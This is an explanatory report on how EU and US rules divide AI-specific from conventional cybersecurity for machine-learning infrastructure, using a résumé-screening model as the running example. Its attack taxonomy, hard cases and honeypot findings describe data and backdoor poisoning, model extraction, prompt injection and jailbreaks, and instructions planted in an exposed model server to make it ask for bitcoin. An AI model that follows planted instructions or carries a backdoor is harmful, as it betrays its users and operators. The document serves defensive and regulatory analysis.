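# Where AI-specific cybersecurity requirements end and conventional ones begin for machine-learning infrastructure

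## The parts of a machine-learning system and the rules that cover them

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its core is a model, which is a mathematical function. A training procedure uses examples to set the numbers in that function, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. The machine-learning infrastructure consists of the data stores, training clusters, software libraries, model registries, inference servers, networks and accounts used to build and run the model.

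Attackers can target either the model or the infrastructure around it. A model-level threat works through what a model learns, receives or outputs. Other attacks exploit a flaw in the surrounding software or a stolen password, as they would against a payroll system. Conventional cybersecurity means the measures that any information system needs, such as access control, patching, encryption, network separation and logging. An AI-specific control, such as testing training data for planted errors, protects against a weakness that exists because a system learns from data or takes direction from its inputs. European and American rules differ in where they separate conventional measures from AI-specific ones, and some don't separate them.

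### From data to a running model

This section follows a model that screens job applications, one of two applications in the draft guidance on securing predictive AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026). The software scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first sorting. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classes such software as a high-risk AI system, which makes it subject to the Act's main product requirements.

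The work starts with records of past applicants and how they turned out. The company keeps these in a data store, such as a database or file storage rented from a cloud company. A pipeline, a chain of programs that run in a set order, takes in the records, cleans them and writes the useful variables, such as years of experience, to a feature store that the later steps read from. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for securing the whole process, assigns this job to a data engineer.

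A data scientist then analyses and prepares the data, trains the model, validates it and exports the result. Training runs on an accelerator cluster, a group of networked servers with chips that do the arithmetic quickly. Most companies rent one. The largest language models need many thousands of chips, though a modest résumé classifier may need only one machine. Either way, the training code depends on software libraries, many of them open-source packages that outsiders maintain.

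The exported model goes into a model registry, which stores each version with its architecture, status, logs and performance figures so that staff can go back to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. An approved version then moves to an inference server, the machine that loads the weights and answers requests. Recruiters' software reaches the server through an interface, usually an API (application programming interface), which is a fixed format for requests from one program to another. Software engineers and DevOps engineers, who automate the release and operation of software, build much of this infrastructure. An MLOps engineer, who does similar work for models, coordinates these engineers and handles deployment.

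Monitoring begins once real applications arrive. Staff look for server faults, as with any software, but they also track the model's confidence and the statistical distribution of its inputs, because a model can fail silently when applicants stop resembling the people in the training data. New hiring outcomes go into the data store for the next round of training. Zhang and colleagues add a dedicated security engineer who runs tests and leads the response to incidents. They count eight roles in all, which suits a large organisation, but two or three people would share them in a small one.

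The same system also divides into layers. The bottom layer is buildings, power, chips and network cables. The next is operating systems and the accounts that set permissions, followed by the libraries, pipelines, registry and serving software, then the data and the weights, and finally the interface. Whoever controls a lower layer can often control the ones above it. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in brain-computer interfaces, treats attacks on registries, serving systems and retraining pipelines as identical to attacks on any cloud application. These attacks still affect the model, because an intruder could replace it with a malicious version or corrupt the retraining loop so that safety-critical behaviour gradually gets worse.

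Different companies often control these layers. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides most of the responsibility among developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who embed it in their infrastructure or maintain it; and data custodians, who control permissions and the integrity of the data. The AI Act uses other terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The two sets of terms match only loosely, because a system operator in ETSI's scheme can be a deployer but can also be a provider if it changes the system. ETSI also recommends that developers and system operators have contracts with the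 cloud company that owns the machines, and that these contracts support compliance with the infrastructure requirements.

### Assets, threats and controls

An asset is anything worth protecting. A threat is a possible event that would harm it, a vulnerability is a weakness that would let that event happen, and a control is a measure that makes the event less likely or less damaging. The weights of the résumé model are an asset. A competitor copying them is a threat, a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open is a vulnerability, and an access rule on that folder is a control.

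Specialists usually classify harm by which of three goals it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or obtain an asset, integrity means that nobody alters it without authority, and availability means that it works when its users need it. Each goal can be violated at the conventional level or at the model level.

| Goal | Conventional example | Model-level example |
|---|---|---|
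| Confidentiality | An intruder with a stolen password downloads the applicants' records | Model extraction: an outsider sends the model many queries and uses its answers to copy its behaviour |
| Integrity | An intruder replaces the approved file in the model registry | Data poisoning: someone plants false records in the training data so that the model learns to favour certain candidates |
| Availability | A flood of network traffic takes the inference server offline | An attacker submits an input built to make the model compute for an unusually long time |

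The columns overlap. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, argued that AI is essentially software, so measures for securing software can be applied to it with some guidance. For example, it classed data poisoning as a form of data manipulation, which existing quality-assurance standards already address without using the word "poisoning". But it also said that some models are too opaque for ordinary quality assurance, and that existing standards did not fully cover the tracing of data and components through a system's life.

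Some controls address both conventional and AI-specific threats. ETSI's example is a cap on how fast a customer may query a model through an API. Operators of ordinary websites use such caps to guard against overload, but here the cap also slows an attacker who wants to reverse-engineer or poison the model.

### Laws, standards and catalogues

A law binds everyone within its scope and usually leaves the technical means open. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. After a postponement, the rules for certain high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied the draft version of the Act's cybersecurity requirement, Article 15, in *Cybersecurity of Artificial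 Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023). It concluded that the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, not directly to its components. A system might therefore comply despite weaknesses in its model if measures elsewhere reduce the risk enough. The centre warned that compliance might not be feasible for some systems built on emerging techniques. A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, such as routers and operating systems.

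Harmonised standards supply the technical detail that these laws leave out. The European Commission requests them, and three recognised bodies write them: CEN, CENELEC (electrical technology) and ETSI (originally telecommunications). A product that follows such a standard can gain a presumption of conformity, which means it is legally assumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, but no others. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since the authorities then have to disprove conformity. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles of the law.

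A published standard brings this benefit only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Adam Leon Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that citation matters because the standards bodies could, in theory, adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

EN 18286, on the quality management system that a provider must run, is the first AI Act standard to be both published and cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the citation followed on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The cybersecurity standard is still a draft, as shown by the "pr" in the title of its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).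 As of December 2026, a provider can therefore gain the presumption of conformity for quality management but not for cybersecurity. On the conventional side, the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026. It sets out general principles, and more than 30 standards are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

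A voluntary standard has no such legal effect. An organisation follows it because a customer or insurer asks it to, or because the advice is good. ETSI's baseline uses "shall" throughout, but its requirements bind only those who choose, or have promised, to follow it. Being a European Standard does not make it a harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to develop those.

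Management-system standards cover how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and checks the results. The best known in security is ISO/IEC 27001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. As Bezombes and colleagues pointed out, it applies to organisations rather than systems, and choosing the right measures for a particular system takes a separate analysis. A company could hold a valid certificate without ever having checked whether its résumé model resists poisoned data. ISO/IEC 42001 is roughly the equivalent for AI management. The European Commission found that its aims and definitions did not fit the quality management system in the AI Act, and asked for the new European standard instead.

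American practice relies more on a control catalogue. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 lists security and privacy controls, each with a code, such as AC-06 for "least privilege", the rule that people and programs get only the access they need. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and many other organisations choose to. Nobody applies every control, and a companion volume sets baselines, which are fixed selections of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adds to or adjusts a baseline for a particular kind of system. In its draft AI overlay, NIST explains that AC-06, which is already in the moderate baseline, should apply to models and pipelines as well as to human users. The overlay project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies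 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Standards bodies assign AI and conventional cybersecurity to separate committees. CEN and CENELEC have one joint committee for cybersecurity and data protection, JTC 13, and another for AI, JTC 21. ISO and IEC likewise have separate subcommittees for AI and information security. The European committees draw on the work of both subcommittees, since agreements between the organisations let them adopt international texts.

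### Four methods of division

Attackers can combine conventional and AI-specific methods. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a case from ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. A team found and extracted the training data and model file behind a service on Azure ML, Microsoft's machine-learning platform. It used them to craft adversarial data, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, and successfully ran these against the live service through an exposed inference API. The first stage was an ordinary intrusion, and the later attack on the model depended on it. Few defenders are organised to see both stages. Different committees write the requirements for each, and a security team with its own budget looks after servers and accounts while data scientists test the model. An auditor who certifies the company's security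 management may never check how the model handles a hostile input. As a result, nobody may be responsible for a weakness that falls between the two areas.

Lawmakers and standards bodies have separated AI-specific cybersecurity requirements from conventional ones in four ways. One is exclusion, where a document covers AI-specific weaknesses and leaves conventional ones to other documents. The draft standard prEN 18282 does this. Its scope includes adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, according to its entry at DIN, the German standards body (*Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026). Another is deemed compliance, where meeting the requirements of one law counts as meeting those of another. The EU has such a rule linking the Cyber Resilience Act to the AI Act.

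NIST's draft overlays assume that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, and select the controls that address risks particular to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* nevertheless describes the security of AI systems as "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure beneath them. ETSI covers conventional and AI-specific controls in a single list of thirteen principles. The list includes requirements to deliver software patches and to record where public training data came from, in case someone has poisoned it.

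## How to tell whether a threat is specific to AI

A standard can exclude conventional threats, or rely on another document to cover them, only if its readers know which threats are conventional. There are at least four reasonable ways to decide whether a threat is specific to AI.

Under the asset test, a threat is AI-specific if its target exists only in machine-learning systems, such as model weights or training data. Under the route test, it is AI-specific if the attacker reaches the target by sending queries or other normal inputs, and conventional if the attacker breaks into a server or account. Under the weakness test, it is AI-specific if it exploits behaviour that the model has learned, and conventional if it exploits flaws in code, settings or passwords. Under the remedy test, it is AI-specific if engineers have to retrain the model, and conventional if they can install a patch or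 block an account.

The tests often agree on whether a threat is specific to AI. When an intruder reads a company's payroll through an unpatched mail server, nothing about the attack involves AI. When a job applicant fills a résumé with phrases that the screening model has learned to reward, the applicant attacks the model's ranking through its normal input and exploits something it learned, and the company has to retrain the model. Many threats fall between these two examples, and whether they count as specific to AI depends on which test is used.

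### Two catalogues of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST report AI 100-2, classifies attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature of ML systems", which amounts to the weakness test. It leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". Its main classes are below, with the access each typically requires. The last two apply to generative AI, which produces text or images.

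| Attack class | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a working model gets it wrong | Control over the input |
| Data poisoning | Adds or changes training examples, to make the model worse in general or wrong about chosen cases | Control over part of the training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Teaches the model to react to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch on an image, and later presents the trigger | Control over training data and later inputs |
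| Model poisoning | Changes the model's parameters directly, or supplies a model with harmful behaviour built in | Control over the model |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that take unusual amounts of time or energy to process | Ability to query the model |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Usually only the ability to query |
| Data reconstruction | Recovers the content of training records | Query access or the model's parameters |
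| Property inference | Learns a general fact about the training data, such as the share of people in a sensitive group | Query access or the model's parameters |
| Model extraction | Learns the model's design or parameters, or builds a model that works the same way | Ability to query the model |
| Direct prompting attack | Writes a prompt that overrides the developer's instructions or restrictions | Ability to query the model |
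| Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in a document or web page that the model will read | Control over that document or page |

An attacker can get this access in many ways, and the definitions cover all of them. An attacker can gain control over training data by stealing a password, or without any break-in by using a product as intended. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from their messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and replace its content.

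Vassilev and colleagues don't apply the weakness test throughout. They include two hardware attacks under model extraction: reading a model's parameters from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, and using Rowhammer, which disturbs neighbouring memory cells. They also mention suppliers who add malicious code to a model. None of these methods is statistical, and the paper probably lists them because the target is a model.

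ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE (2026), lists sixteen tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Of the shared tactics, the first four are researching the target (reconnaissance), gathering tools and accounts (resource development), getting in (initial access) and running malicious code (execution). Others are keeping a foothold after a restart or password change (persistence), gaining higher permissions (privilege escalation), stealing passwords (credential access), avoiding detection (defence evasion), exploring the network (discovery), moving to other machines (lateral movement) and directing them from outside (command and control). At the end, the attacker gathers data (collection), takes it away (exfiltration) or does damage (impact).

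Only two tactics have no conventional counterpart. AI Model Access covers any way of reaching a model, from a public API to physical access to the place where its data is collected. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on, poisoning the target model or crafting hostile inputs.

MITRE ATLAS shares fourteen of its sixteen tactics with ATT&CK, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that attacks on AI are mostly ordinary. The overlap is partly by design, because MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, and the shared tactics also contain AI-specific methods. For example, MITRE lists leaving poisoned training data behind under persistence.

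Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest grade, "feasible", to mean that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The next grade is "demonstrated", and the highest is "realized". Collecting public models and datasets to prepare an attack has the highest grade.

### Five hard cases

The theft of a model takes up two rows below, because an attacker can copy the file or reconstruct it from the model's answers.

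| Case | Asset | Route | Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters training records with a stolen password | AI-specific | Conventional | Both | Both |
| Someone copies the weights from storage | AI-specific | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional, but too late for the stolen copy |
| Someone extracts the model through queries | AI-specific | AI-specific | AI-specific | Neither retraining nor patching |
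| A model file carries malicious code | AI-specific carrier, conventional target | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional |
| Costly inputs overload the inference server | Conventional | AI-specific | Unclear | Conventional |
| A training or serving library has a flaw | Conventional, unless the weights behind it count | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional |

**Altered training records.** An attacker could log in to the data store with a recruiter's stolen password and mark failed hires as successful. The false records would do lasting damage because the model learns from them. The company would have to block the account, restore the records and retrain the model.

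Finding the false records may be the hardest part. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) cites a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, whatever its size. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that was about 0.00016% of the training text. A résumé classifier learns from far less data, so the figure doesn't apply directly, but it suggests that a quick look through the records won't be enough. A light round of further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor either, because researchers have built backdoors that survive it.

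Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". Their suggestions include access controls, data validation and records of where the data came from. For datasets of web addresses, they recommend that the publisher release cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if a file changes, so that anyone downloading the data can check it. A company can therefore use ordinary security tools against an AI-specific weakness.

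Stealing a model's weights by copying the file is a conventional attack by every test except the asset test. The company can block access to the storage folder but can't take back the stolen copy. Retraining produces a new model but leaves the thief with the old one.

In model extraction, the attacker queries the service as a customer would and learns about the model from its answers. Limiting queries and flagging suspicious ones helps, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that a motivated and well-resourced attacker can get around these defenses. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any single training record, offers no guarantee against extraction because it protects the training data, not the model.

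A thief who copies the model file also gets more than one who only queries the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that a model cannot be extracted exactly through queries. Even building a model that behaves the same way is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Particular models can still be easy targets, and researchers have extracted several from commercial online services.

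**Malicious code in a model file.** Some model file formats can hold program code as well as numbers. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) distinguishes code that runs when someone loads the file from unsafe operations that run later, when the model is in use. The attacker probably wants the computer rather than the model, and the victim downloads the file voluntarily, so the threat is much like any other infected download. A scanner can look for the code, and the company can delete the file.

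A backdoor hidden in a model's weights could arrive in the same type of file and by the same route as malicious code. A scanner that looks for code won't detect the backdoor, because it contains none. Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that poisoned models call for new methods, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs of a backdoor. Malicious code and backdoors may therefore require different specialists, even when they come from the same website.

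**Resource-exhausting inputs.** An attacker can send inputs that use up server capacity, which any online service has to protect. Websites with a slow search function have a similar problem. In some models, the weakness is learned. A language model, for example, learns when to stop writing, and an attacker can exploit that with an input that provokes an endless answer. Other inputs are simply long. In either case, operators can cap the length and number of requests, and NIST lists an existing denial-of-service control for its predictive AI overlay.

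A flaw in a machine-learning library is a conventional software vulnerability. Someone made a programming error, an attacker exploits it and the maintainers publish a fix. Only organisations working with models install the library, and the server it runs on may well hold the weights. Those are reasons to add the library to the inventory of software to patch, but they don't make the flaw specific to AI.

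Classifying each step of an attack separately resolves much of the disagreement. Logging in with a stolen password is conventional by any test, and a model learning from false records is a model-level problem. This doesn't help with model extraction or inputs designed to use excessive compute, because the query is the whole attack, so whoever writes the requirement has to choose a test.

The weakness test works best for telling whether a threat is specific to AI. A strict asset test would count the server-room lock as AI security because it protects the model weights, and a strict route test would exclude poisoning carried out with a stolen password. The remedy test helps decide who should fix a problem, but it can't classify a threat that has no fix. The weakness test still needs some care because an attack can exploit two weaknesses at once.

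### How attackers get in

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a honeypot, a fake server that researchers set up to attract attackers. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default. They ran four copies of the honeypot for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two with a cloud company in Frankfurt and two on a university network. The copies received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

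About 79% of the requests were only for the software version or information about the models. Another 19% used the models, mostly with trivial prompts such as simple sums, probably to check that the server worked. Only 19 prompts were attempts to get harmful content. The remaining 1.4%, or 3,983 requests, were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models.

That small last group contained many of the clearest attacks. Some requests had file paths in place of a model's name, trying to reach passwords and cloud credentials. Others tried to make the server contact addresses inside its own network, fetch unknown models from outside or run software that mines cryptocurrency. These are familiar attacks on web servers, delivered through a model's name or settings.

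Model-level attacks appeared too, sometimes in the same campaign. In 27 requests, attackers tried to plant instructions that would make a model ask for bitcoin. They could try this because the server had no login, but the harm would come from the model following the instructions. The route test doesn't help much with an open server, because the same interface accepts prompts from customers and commands from intruders.

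The honeypot's findings are limited because it imitated one product, had no real model to extract, and drew some of its traffic from legitimate research scanners. Elzer and colleagues also excluded attacks on training, so their figures don't cover exposed training clusters. However, they cite evidence that real servers are exposed. One search found nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, and another study counted 152,137 over 362 days.

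Other reports support this conclusion. *Inference-Layer Security* cites honeypots run by the company Pillar Security, which recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days against exposed language-model services. Attackers first exploited a credential nine minutes after obtaining it, and sellers offered access on Telegram and Discord. The same paper lists supply-chain compromises of LiteLLM, a library that connects software to many companies' models, and of Trivy, which scans for known vulnerabilities and isn't an AI product. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites older cases, including a supply-chain weakness in the machine-learning library TensorFlow and 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

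Counting vulnerabilities gives a less clear picture than counting attacks. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared public records with an expert ranking of the main risks to software built on language models. The ranking comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, and both researchers help lead the project that produces it. They collected 7,714 records, and three language models sorted 6,639 of them into twenty risk categories or marked them as outside the list.

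Experts ranked prompt injection first, but in the records it came twelfth, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public.

The way Lambros and Wilson collected the records may explain as much. Almost 95% came from three databases of software vulnerabilities, where a typical entry describes a flaw and its patch. A weakness that nobody can patch is less likely to get an entry. An entry also shows that someone found a flaw, not that an attacker used it. Lambros and Wilson concluded that they couldn't estimate how many cases the sorting had missed for data and model poisoning or for excessive use of computing resources. They relied on the expert vote alone for these two of the five hard cases, so neither has a usable rate.

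The sorting was also unreliable in places. Human reviewers found that 93% of the records filed under prompt injection belonged there, but only 13% of those filed under weaknesses in vector databases, which store text in a form that models can search. More than a third of the records fell outside the list, many because they concerned other kinds of AI. Lambros and Wilson also sorted the records by risk, not by route of attack, so their figures can't show how often attackers used queries and how often they broke in.

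A similar bias affects the study of malicious model files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* starts from a database of security reports on models shared through Hugging Face, then searches GitHub for programs that name those models. This method can trace how known bad files spread, but the database probably omits poisoned models that no scanner has flagged.

Records collected from news reports and the public show yet another mix of incidents. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 companies that sell AI products. Most of the entries concerned harmful or misleading content, which journalists are more likely to notice than a break-in.

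An earlier debate was about whether attackers use model-level methods at all. The title of a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, refers to the mathematical optimisation common in academic attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe one of the paper's case studies, a commercial system for detecting phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples that the system could not classify confidently, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to mislead it, with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

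Those attackers targeted the model without using difficult mathematics. So did the people who used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people to try to fool the identity service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020. Attacks on a model can be simple, so the 2023 paper is weak support for the idea that ordinary server security is enough.

### Is AI security a separate discipline?

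One view is that AI security is ordinary security with new things to protect. Piao and colleagues describe the reasoning behind this view, which is that it matters whether someone violated a security goal, not how they did it. If a command leaks private data, for example, it makes no difference whether it went through a database or a language model. This reasoning is similar to ENISA's earlier argument that data poisoning is a form of data manipulation.

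This view has practical support. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, identifies eleven types of attack unique to AI and links their effects to confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST is building its AI overlays mainly by matching the attack classes in AI 100-2 to its existing controls, although it has also asked whether new ones are needed.

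The fit is imperfect for generative AI, for which Vassilev and colleagues added a fourth goal, misuse, where someone gets around restrictions on what a model may produce. A user who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions may not have stolen, altered or disabled anything. Whether that is a security failure depends on whether security includes controlling what legitimate users do with a product.

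The opposing view starts from how flaws are repaired. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the faulty code, correct it and check that the attack no longer works. A model has no faulty line to correct, and although the engineer can train it on examples of the attack, a slightly different input may still succeed. The training also often makes the model less accurate on normal inputs.

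Defences have a poor record in research. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team bypassed ten methods for detecting hostile inputs, and that another defeated thirteen published defences. A few methods offer mathematical guarantees. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input and takes the model's most likely answer, can prove that small changes to the input won't alter the result. But the proof usually covers only some inputs, and only changes up to a certain size. Most defences for widely used models are supported only by experiments, so a new attack may defeat them.

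People who favour the ordinary view can fairly reply that hardly any conventional software comes with a proof of security either. Engineers assume that parts will fail, so they design systems to limit the damage. Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They advise developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application around it. For example, a model with no access to salary records can't reveal them, whatever input an attacker gives it.

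Conventional security controls work well for limiting what a model can reach or do. They work less well when the product is the model's judgement. A model that ranks résumés could run on a fully patched server, with access only to the application in front of it, and still put the wrong candidate first because someone poisoned its training data. A firewall can't correct that ranking, so the company needs people who can test the model's behaviour, which ordinary security training doesn't usually teach.

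*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes judging a simulated attack by whether it makes the system violate its behavioural objectives, as well as whether the tester takes over a machine. It also warns that a successful attack on a model doesn't always mean the larger system has failed. An altered résumé that causes a hiring model to make an error matters less if a recruiter reads every application.

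The case for separate methods is stronger than the case for a separate profession. The honeypot evidence suggests that an organisation with an open inference server should fix the login before it worries about subtle attacks on the model. It still has to test what the model has learned after that, because conventional measures don't replace those tests.

When someone reports a problem with an AI system, the vendor has to decide whether it counts as a security vulnerability. Piao and colleagues studied the vulnerability policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Model extraction counted as a valid report 90% of the time, close to the 91% for flaws defined by traditional security goals, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The largest group, 115 vendors,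 accepted vulnerability reports but did not mention AI. A researcher who found that such a company's résumé model rewarded planted phrases could report it, but couldn't tell whether the company would treat it as a security problem.

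## What the EU AI Act requires and what its draft cybersecurity standard leaves out

Article 15 of the AI Act sets out the cybersecurity duty for high-risk AI systems, mostly in its fifth paragraph. That paragraph first requires protection of the whole system against outside attackers, then lists attacks on models and their data. CEN and CENELEC are writing a supporting standard, prEN 18282, but have limited it to AI-specific threats. A provider could follow every clause of the standard and still have to prove by other means that its servers, accounts and software are secure.

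### The three sentences of Article 15(5)

Under Article 15(1), a high-risk AI system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout its life. Paragraph 5 details the cybersecurity requirement.

The first sentence requires the system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities. It doesn't mention models or training data. If an intruder gets into the résumé company's inference server through an unpatched library and changes the rankings, the sentence covers the attack, because the intruder has exploited a system vulnerability and altered an output. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025), a paper on language models and security law, explains resilience as the ability to fail gracefully, or only partly and in a controlled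 way, so a system can be resilient even if some attacks succeed.

Two phrases narrow this duty. The first limits it to "unauthorised third parties". A job applicant has permission to upload a résumé but not to fill it with phrases that trick the model, so it isn't clear whether an applicant who does so is "unauthorised". An employee who abuses a valid account may not be a third party. The second phrase limits the duty to attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, and a thief who copies the model weights alters none of these. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also interprets Article 15 as a duty to resist interference with the system rather than to prevent theft or copying of the model.

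The second sentence requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. A company whose model sorts applications for a recruiter to read can probably do less than one whose model rejects applicants without review.

The third sentence deals with AI-specific vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

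- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which here means manipulating pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

"Where appropriate" lets a provider leave out a measure that doesn't fit its system. For example, if a model never learns from data that outsiders can influence, the provider may not need every check for poisoning. But the phrase appears only in the third sentence, so it doesn't weaken the general duty in the first. The word "include" means these measures are only part of what the Act requires. Because Article 15 mentions confidentiality attacks, it is hard to argue that it doesn't cover theft at all.

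*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) breaks the Act's high-risk articles into separate requirements and counts eight in Article 15. Six concern the system's technical properties and behaviour, one concerns process and one concerns documentation. The paper also lists the AI-specific risks that the articles address. It traces model poisoning and the exploitation of model flaws to the third sentence of Article 15(5), and a general vulnerability to cyberattacks to Article 15(1). The list therefore includes a risk that would apply to any software.

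The Act does not quantify the "appropriate" level of security it requires. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into a checklist for hiring software. The checklist leaves companies to choose their own indicators and thresholds and to record the limits of their security measures. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* criticises the word "appropriate" as weaker than "state of the art" and inconsistent with the EU's other cybersecurity laws.

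The criticism goes too far. Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when they meet Article 15. Kamara and Bassini's *The Cybersecurity and AI Nexus in the EU Digital Acquis* also includes the state of the art, the system's intended use and its risks among the factors that determine the acceptable level.

### Servers and networks in Recital 76

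The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, help courts interpret the law but can't create duties themselves. Holistic AI's *Recital 76* reproduces the one on cybersecurity, which distinguishes attacks on AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, from attacks on the system's other digital assets or the underlying information and communications technology (ICT) infrastructure. Under this recital, providers should take suitable security measures, "also taking into account as appropriate the underlying ICT infrastructure".

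This supports a broad reading of "system vulnerabilities", since lawmakers evidently had servers and networks in mind. But taking infrastructure into account involves less than securing it, and "as appropriate" gives providers further discretion. One reason may be that providers don't always run the infrastructure. If an employer installs the résumé software on its own servers, the provider can recommend safe settings but can't patch the machines.

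Kamara and Bassini point out that Article 13 still requires the provider to describe to the employer the system's level of cybersecurity and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. A provider whose software is safe only behind a firewall should therefore tell the employer so.

Recital 76 also covers more kinds of attack than Article 15(5). It includes attempts to compromise a system's "security properties" as well as attempts to alter its use, behaviour or performance. Confidentiality is a security property, so copying the model weights would count even if the model kept working normally. A court could use the recital to read "confidentiality attacks" in the article broadly, but probably not to add a separate duty to prevent theft.

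In a 2023 study, the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, treated conventional measures as part of compliance. Because the Act's cybersecurity duty applies to the whole system, the JRC recommended assessing security risks based on the system's design, then combining established cybersecurity practices with AI-specific controls. The study used the 2021 proposal, and lawmakers later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the list of AI-specific threats. The JRC's reasoning still applies to the final text because the proposal already contained the general duty to resist attacks on system vulnerabilities.

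The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models offer only weak support for a narrower reading of Article 15. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 15 has no similar phrase, so one could argue that lawmakers named infrastructure when they wanted providers to secure it. But the Act had to mention the machines separately in the rules for models because a model is only a set of learned numbers, while Article 15 covers AI systems, which already include more than a model.

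### Two legal disagreements

Legal writers disagree on how much conventional security Article 15 requires, and on whether it requires organisational measures, such as staff training and clear responsibilities, as well as technical ones.

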